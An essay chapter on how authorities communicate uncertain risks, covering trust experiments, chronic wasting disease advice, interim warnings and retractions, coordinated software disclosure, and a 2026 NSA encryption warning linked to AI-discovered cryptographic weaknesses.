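Officials often fear that they will lose trust if an inspector admits a gap in the evidence by writing "we suspect" or "we do not yet know why". In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency hoped that such admissions would increase trust, and paid for research to find out. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, gave people in Oregon invented news stories about pollution, some with a single risk estimate and some with a range. They tentatively concluded that discussing uncertainty made the agency look both honest and incompetent.

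According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants across several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Many readers may not notice the uncertainty at all. In Johnson and Slovic's first test, more than half of the people whose story contained no range said it contained one.

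### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, in which the wording used to admit uncertainty affected trust more than the admission itself. In the first, some participants read only that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

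Across the four experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. If we picked one reader of the plain figure and one reader of the verbal statement at random, the reader of the plain figure would trust the number more about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the second reader had seen the range instead, the share would be about 54%. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal statement and hardly at all with the range.

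The team then tested a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results for COVID-19 figures in a survey of 10,519 people.

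People were not very sensitive to the amount of uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed, and most readers did not take the word "estimated" as a sign of doubt. An authority that writes only "an estimated four cases" is therefore not making the uncertainty clear to most readers.

These results are encouraging for an authority that knows a hazard exists but is unsure of its size, just as nobody doubts that some people are unemployed. Wiedemann and colleagues likewise found no harm to experts' reputation when students read that power lines might account for between 100 and 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia, rather than the single figure of 2,400. But the experts seemed less competent when the doubt was about whether a hazard existed at all. The factory inspector doesn't know whether the grey dust is a hazard and cannot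 give a range, but can still give exact numbers for what is known, such as that four of 30 grinders have a cough.

### Doubt about the evidence itself

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) studied a problem closer to the inspector's in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. In three experiments, 6,489 people in Britain read an estimate of how many people with a positive COVID-19 test would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was high, low or uncertain.

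Calling the evidence high-quality made no significant difference compared with not mentioning its quality. Calling it low-quality or uncertain made people trust the information less and rely on it less in their decisions, whether or not a reason was given. People seem to assume the evidence is good when they are told nothing about its quality. An authority with weak evidence can therefore gain more trust than the evidence warrants by not mentioning that it is weak.

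The reason for the doubt did matter to Canadians in Markon and Lemyre (2013), in *Public Reactions to Risk Messages Communicating Different Sources of Uncertainty*. The 434 participants read a made-up government message about KRP56, a micro-organism newly found in tap water. Half read that it posed no risk and they should keep drinking the water, and half that it posed a risk and they should stop. The message also gave one of three reasons for doubt, or none. Participants then rated the risk to their health from 1 to 8:

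| Reason for doubt | Rating after "no risk" | Rating after "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 4.15 | 5.56 |
| Experts disagree | 4.49 | 4.67 |
| The data are contradictory | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| There is a lack of data | 3.69 | 5.43 |

When experts disagreed or the data conflicted, people rated the risk about the same whichever advice they had read. They seem to have ignored the government and made up their own minds. When data were lacking, the advice influenced them as much as before. The reason for doubt made no significant difference to trust in the government among people who read the warning, but among those who read the reassurance, trust was 4.95 when data were lacking and 3.63 when experts disagreed.

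The participants were mostly young, well-educated people reached through the researchers' acquaintances, with only about 50 per message, and nobody had to give up real tap water. The study is still useful because it tested opposite messages side by side. People who read that there was no risk were more willing to keep drinking the water if the message mentioned a lack of data (4.89) than if it expressed no doubt (3.59). They may have taken missing evidence as a good sign. A slaughterman might have done the same in 1989 on reading that there was no evidence that BSE infected people.

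An authority shouldn't describe a dispute as a lack of data just because that sounds better. If two doctors disagree about the dust, the inspector should say so, and add whether both would wear a respirator in the meantime. If both would, grinders can follow that advice without deciding which doctor is right.

### When a precaution looks like evidence

Readers may learn more from officials' decision to recommend a precaution than from what the officials write. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that mobile-phone radiation is harmful, and believes that officials would recommend a precaution for 80% of real hazards and 20% of harmless things. After hearing such a recommendation, this person should raise their estimate to about 17%. The estimate would stay at 5% only if officials recommended precautions as often for harmless things as for real hazards.

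In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) had 246 people at an Austrian university read that current exposure limits protected the public adequately. Some also read about a precaution, such as keeping phone masts away from schools or tightening the limits. All three precautions tested made people feel more threatened, although the effect of keeping exposure as low as possible narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment with 84 people, a proposal to involve residents in choosing sites for masts lowered trust in health protection. Adding a sentence about scientists' doubts, which were supposed to justify the precautions, made no difference in either experiment.

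A much larger recent test had more reassuring results. In *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece one of three texts. The basic text said that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainty remained. A longer one added advice on reducing personal exposure. The longest also explained the difference between precaution (for possible risks) and prevention (for known ones).

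| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the radiation | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing your own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

The advice made using a phone without precautions seem more dangerous, which is arguably its purpose. It also made people feel more able to protect themselves, and it did not significantly change worry or trust. By contrast, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that precautionary information raised people's sense of risk. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that the kind of precaution explains the difference. Many earlier texts described steps by the authorities, such as stricter limits, which leave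 readers dependent on other people's decisions, whereas readers can choose to use a headset themselves. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not compare the two kinds of precaution.

The longest text was meant to calm people, but it raised worry compared with the basic text. By the arithmetic above, explaining that officials take precautions even against unproven risks should make a precaution less alarming. Perhaps people took the length of the explanation as another sign that something was wrong, or simply thought about the radiation for longer. Worry differed far more between countries than between texts, averaging 4.30 in Greece and 2.55 in Germany.

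Outside the laboratory, even a drastic precaution may have less effect than officials fear. In early 2021, 17 European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over suspected side effects. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 countries, found that the controversy had contributed fairly little to people's reluctance to be vaccinated, which had been growing since the vaccination campaigns began.

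### Trust, belief and action

Many of these findings seem contradictory only because "trust" can mean several things. One grinder might think the inspector is honest, doubt that the dust is harmful, and wear a respirator anyway, while another might believe the notice and not wear one. We can't infer much about the other reactions from an experiment that measures only one of them.

Michael Bang Petersen's team at Aarhus University ran preregistered experiments on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans. The university's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

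Stating uncertainty can also mislead people if the authority overstates it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its statement that there was no link between vaccines and autism with one that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old statement, the new one or neither. The new statement made vaccines seem riskier, reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated, and lowered their trust in the CDC. Hardly any harm can be ruled out completely, so "we cannot rule it out" is informative only if the authority also describes how hard people have looked and what they found.

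The earlier formula shows when admitting doubt might do more harm than good. In the worked example, D, the extra share of the loss that naming the hazard prevents, was 0.42, and a false alarm reduced the authority's credibility by 100. Suppose that writing "we suspect" instead of "we know" halves the credibility lost, to 50, but makes people a little less careful, so D falls to 0.38. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, the softer wording adds 4,000p to the expected harm and reduces the expected loss of credibility by 50(1 − p). On these figures, the softer wording is worthwhile only if p is below about 1.2%, and above that the formula favours expressing more certainty than the authority has.

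There are two reasons not to act on this uncomfortable result. First, an authority that claims to know takes away people's chance to weigh the evidence, a harm the formula leaves out. Second, D may not fall at all. In the tap-water experiment, mentioning a lack of data hardly changed how risky people who read the warning thought the water was. If the same is true of a lack of data about the dust, the honest notice would protect the grinders just as well.

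### The advice to deer hunters

Chronic wasting disease (CWD) is a prion disease, like BSE, that kills deer, elk and moose. It has spread to wild deer in 36 US states, and doctors have never reported a human case. *Chronic wasting disease* (O'Keeffe, 2025), a review of advice to hunters and meat processors, concludes that CWD could infect people and so warrants caution. The officials who write this advice are in much the same position as British officials were with BSE in 1988.

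The main points of CDC's *About Chronic Wasting Disease (CWD)* are these, in order:

| What CDC writes | What it gives the hunter | What is good or bad about it |
|---|---|---|
| The disease "hasn't been shown to infect people" | The strength of the evidence | Leaves the question open, and CDC soon adds that nobody knows whether people can catch it |
| BSE does infect people, and some studies suggest that monkeys could catch CWD by eating infected meat or brain | The reason for suspicion | Lets readers judge for themselves |
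| People would most likely catch it by eating infected meat | The route of exposure | Makes clear that the warning is also for the hunter's family |
| Do not shoot, handle or eat animals that look sick, or eat any found dead | A general precaution | Could imply that a healthy-looking deer is safe |
| Wear gloves, avoid the brain and spine, and do not use kitchen knives | Steps for cutting up the carcass | Easy to follow, and useful against other infections too |
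| "Strongly consider" a test, and do not eat the meat if it is positive | A targeted precaution | Does not explain what a negative test means |
| CDC is monitoring hunters' health | What happens next | Gives no date for an update and no finding that would change the advice |

This is a good specific warning. It names the disease, states the uncertainty, and lists steps hunters can take themselves. Advice of this kind did not raise worry in the experiments in Germany and Greece. The uncertainty also comes from a lack of data rather than disagreement between experts. Hunters may react differently from the people in those experiments, though, because many of them already have a lot of venison in the freezer.

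The most important gap concerns deer that look healthy. An infected deer can take up to a year to develop symptoms, according to the Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Chronic wasting disease* (2026). Southwood's working party on BSE left out infected animals that had not yet developed symptoms. CDC's advice on testing covers such deer, but a hunter who reads only the first instruction might not realise this.

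State agencies differ in how much of this they repeat. The Missouri Department of Conservation reproduces CDC's precautions almost word for word. *Human Health*, from Virginia's wildlife agency (DWR), first states that there is "no evidence" that the disease can naturally infect humans, then passes on CDC's recommendation to discard infected venison. It leaves out both BSE and the monkey studies, so readers aren't told why they should discard the meat if there is no evidence that it can infect them.

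The National Prion Disease Pathology Surveillance Center's *Chronic Wasting Disease (CWD)* notes that prion diseases can take decades to appear. "No evidence" is therefore a weak reassurance about CWD, as it was about BSE.

But Virginia's practical advice is better than CDC's. Virginia explains that a laboratory will report either "positive" or "no prions detected", that the second result makes infection considerably less likely but does not rule it out, and that the test does not certify meat as safe. It warns that normal cooking does not destroy the prions, which matters because cooking is the general precaution most people would rely on. It also recommends labelling packages from each deer, so that a hunter who gets a positive result can find the right ones in the freezer. Hunters would be best served by a single page with CDC's reasons and Virginia's instructions.

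### Writing an interim warning

An authority can write an interim warning in a day if it has agreed beforehand on what to include. Five items are enough: what officials suspect, what they do not know, what to do now, what would change the advice, and when the next update will come. For the grey dust, the notice might read:

> We suspect that the grey dust in the grinding hall harms the lungs. Four of the 30 grinders have a lasting cough, and the dust contains sharp splinters. Nobody has studied this mineral, so we do not know whether it is the cause.
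>
> For now, wear a fitted respirator in the hall, and wet the dust before you sweep it.
>
> We are X-raying every grinder's chest, and a laboratory is measuring the splinters. If the X-rays show scarring, we will stop the grinding. If the splinters are too large to reach deep into the lungs, we will withdraw this warning and look for another cause.
>
> We will post the results here on 1 March, or tell you why we do not have them. (The Factory Inspectorate)

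The experiments support parts of this notice. It uses exact counts instead of "some uncertainty", gives the true reason for doubt, which is a lack of data, and asks for steps that each grinder can take alone. It is also short, because the longer explanation of precaution worried people in Germany and Greece. The complete notice is still a proposal, and no one has shown that it works better than the alternatives.

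Stating what would change the advice helps the inspectorate as well as the grinders. In January the inspector has no stake in the answer. By March the factory may have bought 30 respirators and the owner may be furious. The inspector will then be tempted to explain away any embarrassing result, which is harder to do if the test was written down in advance.

The drawback of setting a date is that the inspector has to write something on 1 March even if the laboratory is late. But a notice that reads "no results yet, keep wearing the respirator, next update on 1 April" shows that somebody is still working on the problem.

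The inspector can draft the notice, test it on a few grinders, correct whatever they misunderstood, and post it the same day. The inspector also files a dated note of the evidence, so that if the warning proves wrong, anyone can check whether it was reasonable at the time. After the CDC experiment, the researchers similarly advised health agencies to document changes of wording openly, match them to the evidence and, where possible, test them first. In an emergency, there may be time to test the notice in only one conversation, but testing shouldn't delay it for months, as the search for perfect guidance did with BSE.

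### Taking a warning back

Admitting doubt at the start makes a later correction less damaging. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. The official either confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective or gave a range of 50% to 70% and explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was nearer 40%.

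Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards both trusted the official less, but the people who had heard the confident version lost more trust and ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The cautious official had been wrong too, because the range was too narrow to include 40%, but admitting that the estimate could change still seems to have helped.

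In December 2020, Stedtnitz led a survey experiment with 2,165 people in which a vaccine's results were worse than expected but still within the announced range. Giving the range did not reduce people's willingness to take the vaccine at first, and it partly protected their confidence in the vaccine later.

Both experiments tested good news that turned out to be too optimistic. When an authority withdraws a warning, the news gets better. People may then be more forgiving because nobody was hurt, or angrier if they lost wages or threw away food. The vaccine results are therefore only indirect evidence about false alarms.

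The evidence on belief is better. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on information after accepting that it was false. They call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read about a warehouse fire and learned that a closet there had held paint and gas cylinders. A later message said the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Participants did this much less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson.

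A bare retraction, such as "the grey dust is not dangerous", may leave grinders blaming the dust, because they still have four coughs to explain. German officials had the same difficulty during the 2011 outbreak, when they had no other food to blame until they began to suspect sprouts. The inspector should give the real cause if it is known, and otherwise say that the coughs are still unexplained.

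The correction also has to reach the people who saw the warning, which means the same door, the same website and the same local doctors. It should go up as soon as the inspector is confident of the result, without waiting for the date of the next update. And it should cover the precautions one by one, because some may still be useful:

> In January we warned you that the grey dust might harm your lungs. We no longer suspect it. The splinters are too large to reach deep into the lungs, and all 30 chest X-rays were clear. We have found mould in the ventilation, which probably caused the coughs.
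>
> You can stop wetting the dust. Keep wearing the respirator until we have cleaned the ventilation. We will tell you when that is done, or by 20 March if it is not. (The Factory Inspectorate)

The inspector writes "we no longer suspect it" rather than "the dust is safe". Clear X-rays cannot rule out a disease that takes 20 years to develop, and nobody has studied what the dust does to skin or eyes. If the inspector declared the dust safe and a grinder later fell ill from it, the second notice would damage the inspectorate's credibility more than the first.

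## When naming a weakness would help attackers

Naming the grey dust cannot make it more dangerous, but naming a flaw in software or encryption can. Such a flaw does harm only when somebody exploits it, and a warning that shows potential victims what to protect also shows attackers what to study.

The formula for the action threshold therefore needs another input, A, for the extra harm per exposed person that attackers do because the warning helped them. That harm arises only if the flaw is real, so naming it is worthwhile when

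p > (X + R) / (LD + S + R − A)

If A is greater than LD + S, naming the flaw does more harm than good at every probability. The formula then gives a threshold above 100%, or a meaningless negative one. More evidence always strengthens the case for naming the dust, but an authority with complete proof of a flaw may still have good reason not to name it.

D and A both change over time. Before a fix exists, users often have nothing to install, so D is close to zero. S was 500 in the worked example, so if D is zero, any A above 500 rules out naming the flaw. If a fix then raises D to 0.42 while A is 10,000 because some users are slow to install it, the threshold falls to about 0.46%, and the flaw is worth naming.

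### Coordinated disclosure

The software industry's usual routine, *coordinated disclosure*, follows the same logic by delaying the specific warning until there is something to install:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw, and the two sides agree on a publication date.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix. They may tell a few large operators early so that those operators can prepare.
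4. On the agreed date, the maintainers release the fix with a warning that names the software, the versions with the flaw and how serious it is.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, either immediately or once users have had time to update.

A publication deadline matters because a company without one may never fix a flaw, and attackers may find it on their own in the meantime. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days for a fix, then publishes the flaw even if no fix is ready. Once a fix is out, attackers can study what it changed, so users who delay installing it are in more danger than before.

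A general alert before the fix can disrupt this routine. How much it helps attackers depends on how far it narrows their search. Attackers learn nothing from "There is a flaw in Windows," since every large program has flaws, but "There is a serious flaw in the part of this program that reads passwords" might save them months. An alert can also help just by revealing that a search will succeed, especially in mathematics, where people may have left a problem alone because they thought it was hopeless. AI has made these hints more useful, because an attacker can have many agents search wherever a hint points.

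PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and that the maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that news of the flaws had leaked earlier that month, and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

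Limiting access to a website is a disruptive general precaution, but these organisations needed it only until they had installed the fix. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Site owners may have acted quickly enough, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Either way, the leak did less damage than it might have if the fixes had been months away.

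### The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

Encryption is much harder to repair than PHP. Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The two main families of systems built on these problems are RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published post-quantum replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use a different kind of mathematics, based on grids of points called lattices. Moving to them means changing browsers, servers, certificates and sometimes hardware.

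The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified networks. On 2 December 2026 it told the operators of those networks to speed up this move immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ...", and that these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat".

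The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure. They wrote that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, but that industry and government should still upgrade quickly. Neither announcement named the algorithm, the companies or the finding. The joint statement also lacked timelines and technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

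Late that evening, technology companies published a statement of support. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. According to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), some versions also listed SpaceX, but Elon Musk said he had missed the request to include it. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, was the most forthcoming: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He wrote that he could not give the details yet, but that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves.

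Some of those who had to respond knew less than Prince. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can change the encryption on millions of computers, but its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* states that nobody had disclosed the nature of the discoveries to the company. Even the no double standard rule makes an exception for people countering a threat, which surely includes Mozilla's engineers.

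### What outsiders worked out

People began to work out the secret within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, read the guidance that the NSA had published with its warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he pointed out that the NSA told operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including every elliptic curve except two large ones. This covered P-256 and Curve25519, two 256-bit curves that protect much of the web. The list did not include RSA, which the NSA suggested as a stopgap along with the larger curve P-384. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

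He also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers. A new quantum method would pose little threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had not mentioned any such progress.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reports a further point from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list a decade earlier. If the NSA would have left P-256 out regardless, its absence is not evidence of a new discovery. A better clue to the urgency was that the NSA now accepted *hybrids*, which combine a post-quantum system with an older one, after previously advising against them.

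NBC News soon reported more details, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and Curve25519. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA was not affected (HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* summarises the story). The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word differently from other people.

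Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack takes fewer steps than its designers promised. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine performing a thousand billion billion steps a second about 11 billion years. If a discovery reduced the work to 2^100 steps, the curve would count as broken, although the same machine would still need about 40 years. People who haven't been told the details of a secret attack don't know how many steps it takes, so "broken" could mean anything from a matter for specialists to an emergency.

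Here is roughly what different audiences could infer by 3 December, and what they could do about it:

| Audience | What they could infer | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a phone and a bank account | Something is wrong with encryption, but it is not an emergency | Install updates |
| Operators of classified US networks | Which algorithms to look for | List them, replace them, and isolate equipment that cannot change |
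| Browser makers | 256-bit curves are probably the problem | Prefer other systems |
| Owners of bitcoin | Their wallets may depend on a weakened system | Sell, or wait for others to change bitcoin's software |
| Attackers | A new method exists, probably against 256-bit curves | Look for it, and record more encrypted traffic |

Browser makers acted quickly. Mozilla decided to offer P-384 ahead of the 256-bit curves whenever post-quantum encryption was unavailable. Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities.

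On 3 December bitcoin fell by as much as 15%, to its lowest price in more than two years, and all digital tokens together lost roughly $170 billion in value within 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13%. It isn't clear that officials who dislike vague warnings should count the bitcoin losses against this one. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if the curves are weaker, a specific warning might have pushed the price down further. Traders had also been losing interest in digital tokens for some time.

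### The wrong discovery

Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices. One described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which the NSA was telling everyone to adopt. The attack is purely theoretical. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped assess the papers, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs.

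A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery separate from these papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the same on 3 December. He said that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected other algorithms already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed that the warning was about the papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* both linked the two.

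Leaving this mistake uncorrected for even a day was dangerous. A company that thought the new standards were the problem might have stayed with the old ones, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Like the officials in the Nipah outbreak, readers had settled on the explanation they already knew. Adding the sentence "This is not the research that Anthropic published on Monday" to the warning would have prevented the confusion and told attackers very little.

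NIST didn't clear this up either. On 3 December it announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the announcement does not seem to address the private disclosures at all.

### Reconciling the two statements

The NSA's own warning is compatible with the joint statement that the agency also signed, although ITPro described the two as contradictory. The NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". The three agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate *and* widespread, so their denial would be true even if a few people were in immediate danger.

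Valsorda suggested that the attack might be barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could afford it. Mozilla's engineers made a similar assumption and planned for an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-resourced states to high-value targets. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the warning a strategic call to arms and not a tactical emergency. Whitehouse went further than the joint statement and said there was no immediate threat at all. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

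Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro another explanation, that the two texts were "answering different questions". One was about attacks today, and the other was about adversaries who record encrypted messages now to read them later. Suppose a clinic sends medical records that must stay private for 30 years, and it needs four years to change its encryption. The last record it sends under the old system has to resist attack until year 34, so the clinic could be in serious trouble even if no attacker can read its records today.

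All of these readings are plausible, and they may all be right. But a hospital manager should not have to analyze the word "and" to find out how worried to be.

### Three tests of the warning

When an authority won't name a flaw, outsiders can still ask whether the step it recommends protects them, when they will learn more, and how they could check the claim.

The NSA's advice offers good protection. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from both elliptic curves and RSA, so they should help whichever of the two has the flaw. An attacker has to defeat both parts of a hybrid. This protection is already available to many people. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic had it, and that people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. Mozilla's figure for Firefox connections was 52%.

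Post-quantum encryption leaves two large gaps. First, nobody can re-encrypt a message that an adversary has already copied. Second, the encryption keeps a conversation private but does not by itself prove who is at the other end. Public websites need post-quantum certificates for that, and Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted authority issues them yet.

Naming the algorithm would mainly help organisations that need a stopgap, since those that can move straight to the new standards would gain little from it. Someone who followed Prince's advice to distrust both RSA and elliptic curves would have had no older system to fall back on, while someone who followed the NSA's guidance would have chosen 3,072-bit RSA or P-384.

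The warning fails on timing because neither government text gave a date for fuller disclosure, and Prince wrote only that he couldn't share the details "yet". It would be unfair to complain that the details were still secret on 5 December, since only three days had passed. But coordinated disclosure normally starts with a date, and the agencies could have promised an update by a certain day without first deciding what to include.

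Outsiders cannot check the claim about the secret discovery either. Anthropic allowed partial checking of its lattice papers by giving drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. The cryptographers released their own assessment on the same day as the papers. The closest thing to an independent opinion on the secret discovery is Whitehouse's, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

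The finders could at least publish a *hash* of their paper now. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can later compute from the paper to confirm that nobody has altered it. They would need to hash the whole paper with a long random number added, because people can guess something as short as a title and test the guess. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's then secret lattice paper, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The finders' hash would later show what they had known in December, though it would not prove that the discovery was real.

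Without any such check, people have to judge the agencies' motives. The NSA reads other countries' messages, so it has a reason to play down weaknesses it can use. By the logic of Crawford and Sobel's model, alarms such as "Move off these curves" are therefore more believable than reassurances such as "no immediate and widespread threat", because the alarms go against the NSA's interest in spying. The NSA might still want everyone to move to something it can secretly read, but its acceptance of hybrids makes this less likely, since it would have to break the older half as well.

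### The case for secrecy and the case against

The best reason to withhold the finding is that nobody can repair the internet by a set date. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, and some equipment will need new hardware. If only a few states could afford the attack now, publishing the finding would give the attack to others, who would probably make it cheaper. Publication would also give adversaries earlier access to the contents of messages they have stored. Even research on such attacks may be dangerous while the old systems are in use. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Keeping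 the finding secret for a few months would do little harm to ordinary users, who would install the same updates whether or not they knew which curve was weak.

The best reason to reveal more is that part of the secret is already public. A capable attacker can read Valsorda's post as easily as a defender can, so the people who still don't understand the danger are mostly those without a cryptographer to ask. They cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears that they will rush into an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing, and bring down important systems. Secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA had long known of the weakness and used it. There is no proof of this, but the NSA has faced a similar accusation before. In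 2014 Bloomberg reported that it had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, for at least two years, which the NSA denied. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such weaknesses, but Soghoian thinks that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

These arguments mostly concern different pieces of information. The case for secrecy is strong for the method of attack, which would help attackers a great deal and most defenders hardly at all. It is much weaker for the name of the algorithm, at least since the NSA published guidance that pointed to it. It is weaker still for the next update's date and for the fact that Anthropic's papers were a separate matter. The agencies could have kept the method secret and written:

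> AI companies have found a weakness in some of the encryption in use today, separate from the research Anthropic published on Monday. We do not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. We recommend that network operators move to the post-quantum standards as soon as they safely can, and use 3,072-bit RSA or the P-384 curve where they cannot move yet. We recommend that home users install updates when they arrive. We will tell you more on 15 March 2027, or explain why we cannot.

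Chrome should have stopped trusting the certificate authorities' P-256 keys by that day, so fuller disclosure would probably do less harm. Apart from the date, the notice repeats only what officials had made public by 3 December, so attackers would have learned almost nothing new from it.

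## Telling the public about uncertain AI risks

Even the companies that build AI systems can only estimate many of the risks, whereas whoever found the weakness behind the NSA's encryption warning could test it. Developers and governments have warned about AI that helps people make biological weapons or break into computers, and about losing control of AI. People already use AI to break into computers. Laboratories can partly test whether it helps people make biological weapons, but the loss of control is mostly a forecast.

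### Help with biological weapons

In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, an AI model, with two new kinds of protection. Filters called classifiers block requests that look like work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tighter security makes it harder to steal the model and run it without the filters.

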